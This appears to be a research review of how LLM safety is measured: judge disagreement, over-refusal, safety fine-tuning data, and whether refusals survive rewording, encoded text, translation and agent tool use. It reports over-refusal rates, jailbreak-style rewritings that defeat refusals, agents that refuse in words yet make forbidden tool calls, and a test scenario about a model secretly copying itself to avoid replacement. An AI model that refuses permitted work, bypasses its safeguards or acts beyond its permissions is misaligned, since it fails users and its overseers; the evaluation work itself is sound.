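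Other judges use different standards, with very different results. Huang and colleagues applied eight existing methods to the same 330 responses, none of which contained an explicit refusal. The methods detected between 0% and 99% of the successful attacks. Huang and colleagues' own method did far better, with 97% accuracy, but it was built around the same definition of success that the human labels followed. A method that counts any willing answer as unsafe was bound to do badly on this test.

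Incoherence can also make a model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues followed up the work by Fraser and colleagues in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), measuring accuracy and safety before and after fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and its accuracy on such questions rose from 78% to 87%. The share of its responses that the judge, Llama Guard, labelled harmful also rose, from 27% to 49%. Some versions of the model had begun to answer safety questions with single letters, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though replying "C" to a request for help with a crime is useless and harms nobody.

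Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, alongside safety results. High perplexity is a sign that the responses may be incoherent. Labelling useless responses separately, as Wei and colleagues did with off-topic ones, would also help.

Even for more coherent models, the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of requests from BeaverTails.

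### Do agent-safety benchmarks measure safety or ability?

Ability and safety are especially hard to separate for agents, because a harmful task may take many steps. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels the unsafe ones. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower.

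Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but also had one of the lowest scores on a test of graduate-level science. The AgentHarm score doesn't show how often the model declined and how often it tried and failed.

However, the audit suggests that one of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures some willingness to help with harm as well as ability. Wang and colleagues compared the models' ranks on the benchmarks with their ranks on two knowledge tests. After adjusting for knowledge, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate set of harmful prompts. The uncertainty is large (0.17 to 0.97), though, and knowledge is only a rough proxy for skill as an agent.

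How much a benchmark reflects ability can depend on which of its scores a researcher reports. R-Judge, for example, can be scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly. This score had a correlation of 0.71 with one knowledge test, but the share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside safety

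A shift that makes a model refuse more of everything can look like a gain in safety even when the model has become much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a chat model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of similar-looking harmless ones, and after a shift it refuses 98% and 40%. Its unsafe response rate has fallen from at most 5% to at most 2%. But its balanced accuracy, if we count refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as correct, has dropped from 95% to 79%.

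A general quality test may miss this, because questions about algebra or history rarely resemble harmful requests. Researchers therefore need a third pair of measurements, the over-refusal rate before and after the shift, using the same harmless requests each time. The measured rate depends heavily on which requests are used. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks.

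## How far do a few hundred safety examples carry?

LIMA's 13 safety examples were too few to show what safety training can do. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues tested between 100 and 2,000. They added these to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca set and fine-tuned three open pretrained models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on the mix. The safety examples began as questions that crowd workers had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction and supplied a safe response, usually a refusal.

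### Fewer harmful responses, unchanged benchmark scores

Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B followed most harmful instructions. The researchers read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. A model trained to predict crowd workers' ratings scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Adding 100 safety examples lowered these scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. OpenAI's content filter showed the same trend, as did a blind comparison of response pairs by two of the researchers. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results.

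General quality hardly changed, as these scores for LLaMA 7B show:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The first three tests measure accuracy on questions with known answers. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of the model's responses that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. That test used only 300 prompts, so the apparent gains on it could easily be noise.

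Including 2,000 safety examples in the training data did not hurt the model's performance on these benchmarks, but the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, including a question about where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind, and later work supports this.

### From questions to instructions

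Most of the harmful test prompts were short, direct instructions, like the safety examples. To see whether the form mattered, Bianchi and colleagues trained other models on the original safety questions, or on an equal mixture of questions and instructions. For instance, a question about how to break into a house replaced an instruction to write a guide to breaking in. Models trained on questions had fairly low harm scores, but they followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety instructions. The mixture also worked better than questions alone.

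So the protection carried over only partly, although both versions asked for much the same help. One possible reason is that Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so the 20,000 general examples may have taught the models to comply with prompts phrased as instructions, which the safety questions did not cover. But the safety instructions were also more varied than the questions, because the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for diverse types, such as lists and poems, and that variety may explain some of the difference.

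A later experiment by Xiao and colleagues fits the first explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 instructions in the style of either lists or poems, with 50 safety examples mixed in. Safety examples in other styles gave some protection when the instructions were in list style, but only examples that matched the instructions' style fully preserved the model's safety in both cases.

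Transfer between two forms of request can also work better in one direction than the other. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that either answer questions about an image or give the coordinates of something in it. Teaching a model to refuse harmful questions barely changed how often it refused harmful coordinate requests. Teaching it to refuse harmful coordinate requests increased refusals of both kinds, but the model then also refused 55% of the harmless image questions in one benchmark. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have been general caution.

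### From opinions to actions

Bianchi and colleagues also compared how models responded to harmful instructions and to opinion questions on the same subject. They might ask a model whether it agreed with a hostile claim about migrants, and separately tell it to write an argument for that claim. The models gave safer responses to the opinion questions, but still produced unsafe responses when told to write the argument.

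This is weak evidence that safety training failed to carry over, because even the model without safety examples gave safe opinions. It must have learned them from something else, probably pretraining. The result does show that a model can reject a claim when asked about it and still argue for it on request. The opinion questions all began with "Do you think that", so other wordings might give different results.

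Agents can show a similar inconsistency between what they write and what they do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was for plain chat, and another gave the model tools for actions such as placing trades or changing a student's grade. Across five open models from 2024 and 2025, 10% to 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools.

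These models had presumably had much more safety training than Bianchi's. But the wording also changed between versions, since the agent prompts mentioned specific tools. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the developer's instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

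### Repairing one gap

If safety examples don't cover some form of request, a developer can add refusals in that form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, after finding that refusals in many chat models did not carry over to harmful requests reworded in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests.

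They also mixed in ordinary conversations, to stop the model from refusing too much. The number of refusals stayed at 394 throughout, and only the number of conversations changed:

| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Unsafe responses to reworded requests | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
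| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A request counted as a failure if any of 20 attempts got an unsafe response, so these rates are much higher than single-attempt rates. The 74% seems to come from all 100 requests and the later figures from only the 50 test requests, because two other judges gave the original model scores of 47% and 5%, and 50 requests can only produce even percentages. A before-and-after comparison should use the same questions, and this one apparently doesn't, but that can hardly explain a fall from 74% to zero.

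Refusals learned on 50 reworded requests carried over very well to 50 others, so the model did not need a separate example for every harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that the refusal examples used to train current models lacked this kind of rewording, and they class the failure as mismatched generalisation. The success of their fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, and extra examples could also help if the original refusal examples already included such rewording.

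The same 394 refusals produced over-refusal rates from 6% to 61%, so the number of safety examples is of little use unless you also know the size of the rest of the training set. Even the best compromise, the 2% mix, failed on about a quarter of the test requests. That was still better than Llama 3 8B, which failed on 27% of reworded requests and over-refused 19% of the time.

Reducing safety failures on one form of text may also do little to reduce them on another. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), extra refusal examples in ordinary text reduced failures on another form of text only from 40.3% to 38.3%.

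### How much safety data is enough?

Very little data can make a model start refusing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough for models that reason in writing before they answer. All ten paired a harmful request with the same style of refusal, and the models went on to refuse many harmless requests too.

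A few hundred safety examples work well against openly harmful requests but less well against other harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples from Bianchi's dataset. The model complied with 2% of the requests in each of two sets of openly harmful prompts. It complied with an average of 21% on four other safety benchmarks, which include disguised requests and a wider range of harms. Because these benchmarks use different requests, the gap can't be attributed to phrasing alone.

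Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, looked for when more safety examples stop helping. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, already tuned on Alpaca, on 2,000 harmful prompts from the same collection as the safety examples. Its unsafe response rate was 2.75% after 600 examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. The rate had mostly levelled off by 1,000 examples, which agrees well with Bianchi and colleagues. But the rate on prompts from the training collection can level off long before a model is safe on less familiar prompts.

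Li and colleagues also compared small and large data sets on prompts from other sources. One of the large sets comes from *TRIDENT*, in which Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model play many different characters to write varied harmful requests. Another, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples based on real users' attempts to get around refusals, along with harmless look-alikes. Li's own set has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes. The table gives average unsafe response rates, with average over-refusal rates in brackets.

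| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, 2,400 at random | 2.3% (52.1%) | 5.1% (35.4%) |
| Wu and colleagues, all 19,000 | 2.0% (49.2%) | 2.8% (40.4%) |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 at random | 17.7% (36.8%) | 10.2% (33.2%) |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% (28.5%) | 10.1% (28.5%) |
| Li and colleagues, 2,400 | 4.4% (27.7%) | 9.7% (15.9%) |

Using about eight times as much of Wu's data barely changed Llama's safety but nearly halved Qwen's unsafe response rate. With WildJailbreak, the larger set made Llama safer but did not help Qwen. In each case, the source of the examples mattered at least as much as their number. WildJailbreak might work better when mixed with general instructions, as its developers used it, but Li and colleagues did not mix it this way.

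More safety data can also reduce general quality. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2 7B on about 260,000 general examples and varying amounts of safety data. With 60,000 safety examples, its average score on a range of ability tests fell from 79.5% to 71.0%. A version with 14,000 safety examples, chosen to balance different types of harm, scored 80.4%. It also gave safe responses to 91% of difficult prompts from Alibaba's search app, compared with 77% for the version with 60,000, although the latter was slightly safer on a public safety test. The version with 14,000 examples was also trained with a modified method, so the choice of data may not explain all of its gains.

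The point at which extra examples stopped helping depended on the type of harm. For prompts with a malicious purpose but no openly harmful content, that point came at about 3,000 examples of that type. This suggests that more examples can reduce the weakness LIMA showed on implied intent.

Prompts that contained harmful terms or facts without malicious intent were harder. The model gave safe responses to 73% of them after training, but to 90% when it could also look up information and check its own answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model often lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger. A safety example can teach a model to refuse requests for an illegal drug, but that doesn't help if the request uses a chemical name the model doesn't recognise.

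### Variety of harms

Many safety datasets cover a narrow range of harms. In the six that Wu and colleagues examined, most requests concerned violent crime, non-violent crime or sexual content. In their tests, varying the wording, the type of harm or the way a request was disguised made a model substantially safer.

Choosing examples for variety can help when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 examples selected for a range of harm categories and clear refusals cut a model's harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.19, while random selection cut it to 1.48. The gap between the two methods isn't much larger than the reported margins of error, 0.14 and 0.11.

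Li and colleagues measured the variety of prompts by what they activated inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. They chose short prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible. With 1,200 examples chosen this way, 10.0% of responses to one set of disguised requests were unsafe, compared with 19.7% when examples were chosen at random. For the matching plain requests, the rates were 2.2% and 3.5%.

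The researchers chose a low learning rate for those runs partly because it made differences between data sets clear. With stronger training and 2,400 examples from Wu's collection, the average unsafe response rate was 2.1% for selected examples and 2.3% for random ones. Careful selection may matter little once the collection is varied and the sample is large enough.

### Harmless look-alikes and the wording of refusals

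The evidence for including harmless look-alikes is stronger. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 safety examples alone, its average over-refusal rate was 56.5%. Replacing half of them with harmless look-alikes reduced this to 27.7%, while the unsafe response rate rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. When the model was trained on look-alikes alone, 27.4% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe.

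Harmless look-alikes seem to work best when they closely match the harmful examples. In *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a model trained to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions also refused harmless ones in the same format. Adding matched harmless questions fixed this and kept the safety gain. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful ones left more over-refusal, although the model also gave fewer unsafe responses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion balanced their refusals only with general conversations, so harmless requests reworded the same way might have given a better compromise.

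Over-refusal also depends on how the refusals are written. Most responses in Bianchi's dataset open with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim removed the apology from their 256 examples and kept the explanation. Llama then answered 71% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, up from 39%. They attribute the change to the model relying less on surface cues. Compliance with openly harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations named the specific act requested, the model answered 80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 5% of the harmful requests.

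## Does safety fall further than quality when the same requests come in another form?

Few studies measure a model's quality and its safety under the same change of prompts. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, a September 2026 study from the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, measured both and found a very large safety–quality gap. It used an artificial change, rewriting prompts by reversible rules that alter how the text looks but keep its meaning. Hardly anyone writes to a chat model this way, so the form should have been new at every stage of training. With a translated prompt, by contrast, a model may have learned a lot or a little of the language in pretraining.

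### An artificial change of form

At first, the models could not work with rewritten text. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 79% and 91% on three ordinary tests and zero on the rewritten versions. It also gave no unsafe responses to rewritten harmful requests, presumably because it couldn't read those either. The researchers therefore first taught the models the new form. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, they put worked examples in the prompt instead.

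They then gave each model plain and rewritten versions of the same 400 held-out prompts, 100 from each of four sets: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AdvBench (openly harmful requests). The researchers converted the responses back to English and counted a response as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed that it was. In the main experiment, a tenth of the teaching examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the fine-tuned models' results on plain and then on rewritten prompts, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

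| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Unsafe responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |

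Llama's mathematics score changed by one point, while its unsafe response rate rose by 64 points. GPT-4.1 mini lost at most 10 points on any quality test, while its unsafe response rate rose by 61 points. These differences are large enough that safety fell further than quality whether we compare percentage points or log-odds. The two models that learned from examples in the prompt also became less safe. Gemini's unsafe response rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, with a quality loss of at most 7.3 points, and Claude's unsafe response rate rose from 0% to 12.0%.

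Two of the open models don't fit the pattern. Mistral already answered 80% of the plain harmful requests, so its safety could not fall much further. Qwen's quality, as measured by the mathematics test, fell 70 points, while its safety fell 63.

Exam questions are quite unlike harmful requests, so the researchers also turned the AdvBench prompts into harmless ones with the same structure. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. The share of these harmless requests that the models fulfilled fell by only 0.7 to 4.4 points after rewriting. This is the fairest comparison in the study, and the gap between the fall in safety and the fall in quality is as wide here as in the others. Qwen's share went from 85.3% to 83.7%, so its trouble with mathematics did not come from a general failure to understand the new form.

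Other checks also supported the result. A person who labelled GPT-4.1 mini's responses agreed with over 93% of the automated labels, and two other sets of rewriting rules gave similar results for Llama. The unsafe response rate still rose sharply in larger models, from 2% to 63% for Llama 3 70B and from 11% to 67% for Gemma 4 31B, while their quality scores changed by four points at most. But the increase was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 13.3% to 18.7%.

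As the researchers corrupted the rewritten text more heavily, Llama's scores on the quality tests fell towards zero. Its unsafe response rate also fell towards zero for two of the three kinds of corruption. With the third kind, up to 36% of responses were still unsafe at the heaviest level, where the test scores were about zero. At a slightly lighter level, human readers found that 40% of responses to the matched harmless requests still followed the instruction at least partly. A model can therefore score about zero on these tests and still understand enough to do harm, which a study that used only such tests would have missed.

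### Did the adaptation teach the models to comply?

The models in the table were trained on examples of harmful requests being answered in the new form, so their failures can't all be attributed to safety training not carrying over. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B using only harmless training examples. The model still answered 40.3% of the rewritten harmful requests unsafely, compared with 1.7% of the plain ones.

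Fine-tuning had also lowered the model's quality on plain prompts, and a comparison within the fine-tuned model leaves out that loss. Safety still fell further than quality when both are measured against the original model on plain prompts. Quality fell by 9 to 13 points on the three tests, while the unsafe response rate rose from zero to 40%.

But harmless examples may teach compliance too. Every example in the new form paired a request with a helpful answer, never a refusal, so a model could easily learn to answer any request in that form. In that case, the study would show that a new habit can displace safety training in that form, not that safety training never reached it.

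Adding refusals in plain English to the training data hardly helped, while adding the same refusals in the new form cut the unsafe response rate from 40.3% to 8.3%. This drop doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. The new refusals could have filled a gap in the safety training or broken a habit of always answering.

In another experiment, Llama had to restate each request in plain English before responding. Its unsafe response rate was then only 14.3%, and its quality scores stayed about the same. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 49.3% to 20.7%. It seems that the models still had their safety training but that requests in the new form often failed to trigger it. If the models had a firm habit of answering anything in that form, restating the requests should not have lowered the rates. Llama also wasn't uniformly willing to help when it didn't have to restate the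 request. In one run it complied with 41% of the harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear responses to the other 49%.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Gemini and Claude, because nobody changed their parameters, so no training could have overwritten anything. With only harmless examples in the prompt, Gemini's unsafe response rate rose from 1% to 11% and Claude's from 0% to 28%. Gemini lost no more than 6 points on any quality test. Claude lost 5 points on both science and mathematics but 31 on MMLU, so whether its safety fell further than its quality depends on the test. The researchers attribute some of the MMLU loss to Claude declining to answer.

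The answer is only partial because the examples in the prompt also showed only compliance, and a model can learn to comply from its prompt as well as from its training. Claude's results are odd in another way, because it did worse when all the examples were harmless (28%) than when a tenth of them were harmful (12%). Perhaps the harmful examples made the model more likely to refuse, or triggered a filter in front of it.

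Newer commercial systems mostly refused the rewritten requests. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the harmful ones and refused 70% of them in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals, which the researchers attribute to changes in Anthropic's filtering. Refusing to work with an unusual form of text keeps a model safe in that form but also makes it useless there. This is acceptable for a form that no ordinary user needs, but it would be a terrible solution for a language like Bengali.

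Other trained behaviours weakened along with the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers also tested how often Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini sided with a user's stated opinion against the reference answer. On rewritten prompts, the rate rose from 52.0% to 68.7% for Gemini and from 56.0% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. A third test described two people, such as a janitor and a professor, and asked which of them had done better at school, without giving any evidence. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but Gemini chose the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time on plain prompts and 15.7% on rewritten ones, and GPT-4.1 mini went from 7.3% to 28.7%. Because these tests have correct answers, careless reading could account for some of the rise. As before, the teaching examples included harmful ones.

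### Other languages

Translation is a far more ordinary change of form, and it usually affects quality too. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. They also studied attacks, but the results below are for 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection with no attack applied. GPT-4o judged the responses, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili.

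The models tended to be less safe in languages they knew less well. Across the six models and the eight languages with data, the rank correlation between accuracy on a translated knowledge test and the unsafe response rate was −0.70. That figure pools all the models, so it could mean that weak models are unsafe in every language. But if we calculate the correlation separately for each model from the published rates, it is between −0.72 and −0.98 for five of them and +0.31 for the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4. Eight languages per model is a small sample, but safety and quality seem to fall together in most of these models.

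A correlation cannot tell us which of the two falls further. Bengali is a useful test case, because it has both accuracy scores and labels that native speakers checked. These are the changes from English to Bengali:

| Model | Correct answers | Unsafe responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87% → 76% | 4.0% → 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 79% | 6.0% → 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% → 63% | 13.5% → 38.0% |
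| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% → 40% | 6.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79% → 54% | 2.0% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% → 45% | 11.5% → 44.5% |

Safety clearly fell further than quality in three of the six models, all of them open. For these three, both Llama models and the smaller Qwen, the gap appears in percentage points and in log-odds. For the larger Qwen, the result depends on which scale is used. GPT-4o lost more quality than safety in percentage points and about as much of each in log-odds. Claude lost 12 points of accuracy and became safer, although the difference is only 12 unsafe responses in English against 3 in Bengali.

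Like Claude, Llama 3.3 70B can be less safe in English than in other languages, according to Neuwinger and colleagues. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same in 22 of 61 configurations of commercial models. This is less widespread than it sounds, because the 61 come from 16 models, mostly run at several levels of randomness, and 16 of the 22 are versions of Grok. Grok answered 22.0% of harmful prompts unsafely in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali seems to explain little of this gap, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, which changed the unsafe response rate by less than one percentage point.

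They also tried to separate the reasons why a given prompt fails in a given language. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which models the chance of a correct answer from a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. Here a safe response counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ turns the result into a probability. Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, γ is the difficulty the language adds to all prompts, and τ is any remaining difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The factor α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few badly wrong translations produced extreme values. Bad translation is therefore a poor general explanation for failures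 outside English, at least in this set of prompts. Prompts with a high τ were often about physical harms such as theft and weapons.

The safety gap between languages has become small for the leading commercial models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a repeat of an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The test compares unsafe response rates in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with those in four widely used languages, including English. The difference was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. It was reportedly within one point for frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8.

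*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scored the safety of 14 models from 0 to 1, had similar results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across four languages. The other 12 scored on average 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, or about 0.04 lower in the three languages besides English. The largest drops were for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.12) and Llama 3 8B (0.08), while both DeepSeek models did slightly better outside English. Human annotators in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm.

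The size of the gap for any one model is harder to establish. Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 45% of harmful requests in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 10.7% for the same model and language, using 75 prompts. Both studies took their prompts from HarmBench, but they selected different ones and used different judges. The second study's judge had only 1 billion parameters. Both found the model safer in English, where the second study recorded no unsafe responses.

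Translated prompts may also leave out culture-specific harms. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in their translated requests with local ones, such as the name of a regional extremist group. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, gave unsafe responses to 10.1% of the translated requests and 12.2% of the localised ones. But most models gave unsafe responses less often to the localised requests, and Gemma 4 31B's rate fell from 4.2% to 2.5%. The researchers localised only the requests where a local term fitted, so the two sets differ in more than their wording. Some of the local names may also make the harm easier to recognise.

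### From chat to agent tasks

An agent can receive much the same request as a chatbot, but it can act on it. Many safety tests still only ask a model what it thinks or would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent based on the same model will do. They point to four differences:

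- Input: a test might tell the model outright that its company will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to pick this up from an email, somewhere among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- Output: the model in the test chooses from a few given answers, while the agent builds its own course of action out of many small steps, each of which may look innocent.
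- Interaction: the agent sees the results of each step and adapts to them.
- Internal processing: the software around the agent gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

They make the same argument about safety training, which mostly uses comparisons between short text responses to short text prompts. For example, they cite a finding that standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

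Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give good reasons to expect a difference in safety, but not to expect agents to be less safe. Several of their examples show only that tools and planning make a model more capable. They also cite work in which models became safer after being trained to reason about written safety rules before responding. They call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

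The matched chat and tool requests from Gupta and colleagues test the point more directly. Their main measure, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call, counts changes in one direction only. It leaves out requests that a model did not refuse in chat but handled safely with tools. The overall rates give a different picture:

| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe tool call |
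| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% |

Only Qwen was clearly less safe with tools. Three of the models made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. This comparison is rough, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and the models often called no tool at all. The data show that a model that refuses in chat may not refuse as an agent, so testing only the chat version can miss unsafe behavior. They do not show that safety generally falls when a model gets tools.

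Gupta and colleagues also wrote a third version of each request that pressured the model to comply. With this version, the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call rose from 52% to 66% for Qwen, stayed at 23% for Llama, and fell slightly for Gemma. The mismatch therefore occurs even without deliberate pressure.

Frontier models can refuse a request in words and still act on it in the same task. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six of them tools in areas such as finance, education and law, and recorded whether each model attempted a forbidden call. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden calls in 80% of harmful tasks, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five. Claude's lead came mostly from making no tool calls at all, as it did in 74% of the tasks. When the models did use a tool, all six stayed within the rules only 11% to 24%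 of the time.

GPT-5.2's refusals were the most likely to be accompanied by a forbidden tool call. When its instructions encouraged tool use, it refused in its final message in 266 tasks, but had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude the figure was 7%. Instructions that stressed safety helped every model, and raised GPT-5.2's share of tasks without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Even with these instructions, there were 219 cases across the six models where a model refused but also attempted a forbidden call.

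These cases may be less alarming than they sound. The scoring used the model's last message, after all the tool calls, and in most of the areas any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened a file, saw personal details and then declined to pass them on would be scored as refusing in words but misbehaving in action. Cartagena and Teixeira think exploration is an unlikely explanation where there was only one forbidden call, as in 76% of the 219 cases. But one call followed by a refusal is what I would expect from a model that detected the problem only after opening the file. Opening the file may still be a serious breach in a hospital.

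Five of their seven scenarios in each area also used known ways of getting round refusals, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals it had refused in chat. That result doesn't describe ordinary use either, because people had rewritten the prompts for the agent.

In some of the failures, the model seems to have misjudged who is responsible. In one task, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to go along with it. It then requested four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". A chatbot has no access controls to rely on, so learning to refuse requests in chat may not prepare a model for this kind of decision.

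This evidence doesn't settle whether safety falls further than quality when a model becomes an agent. To find out, researchers would have to score the same harmless and harmful tasks both in chat and with tools. Gupta and colleagues report the share of harmless requests on which some models used a tool (83% for Llama, 40% for Command R), but that doesn't measure how well the models did.

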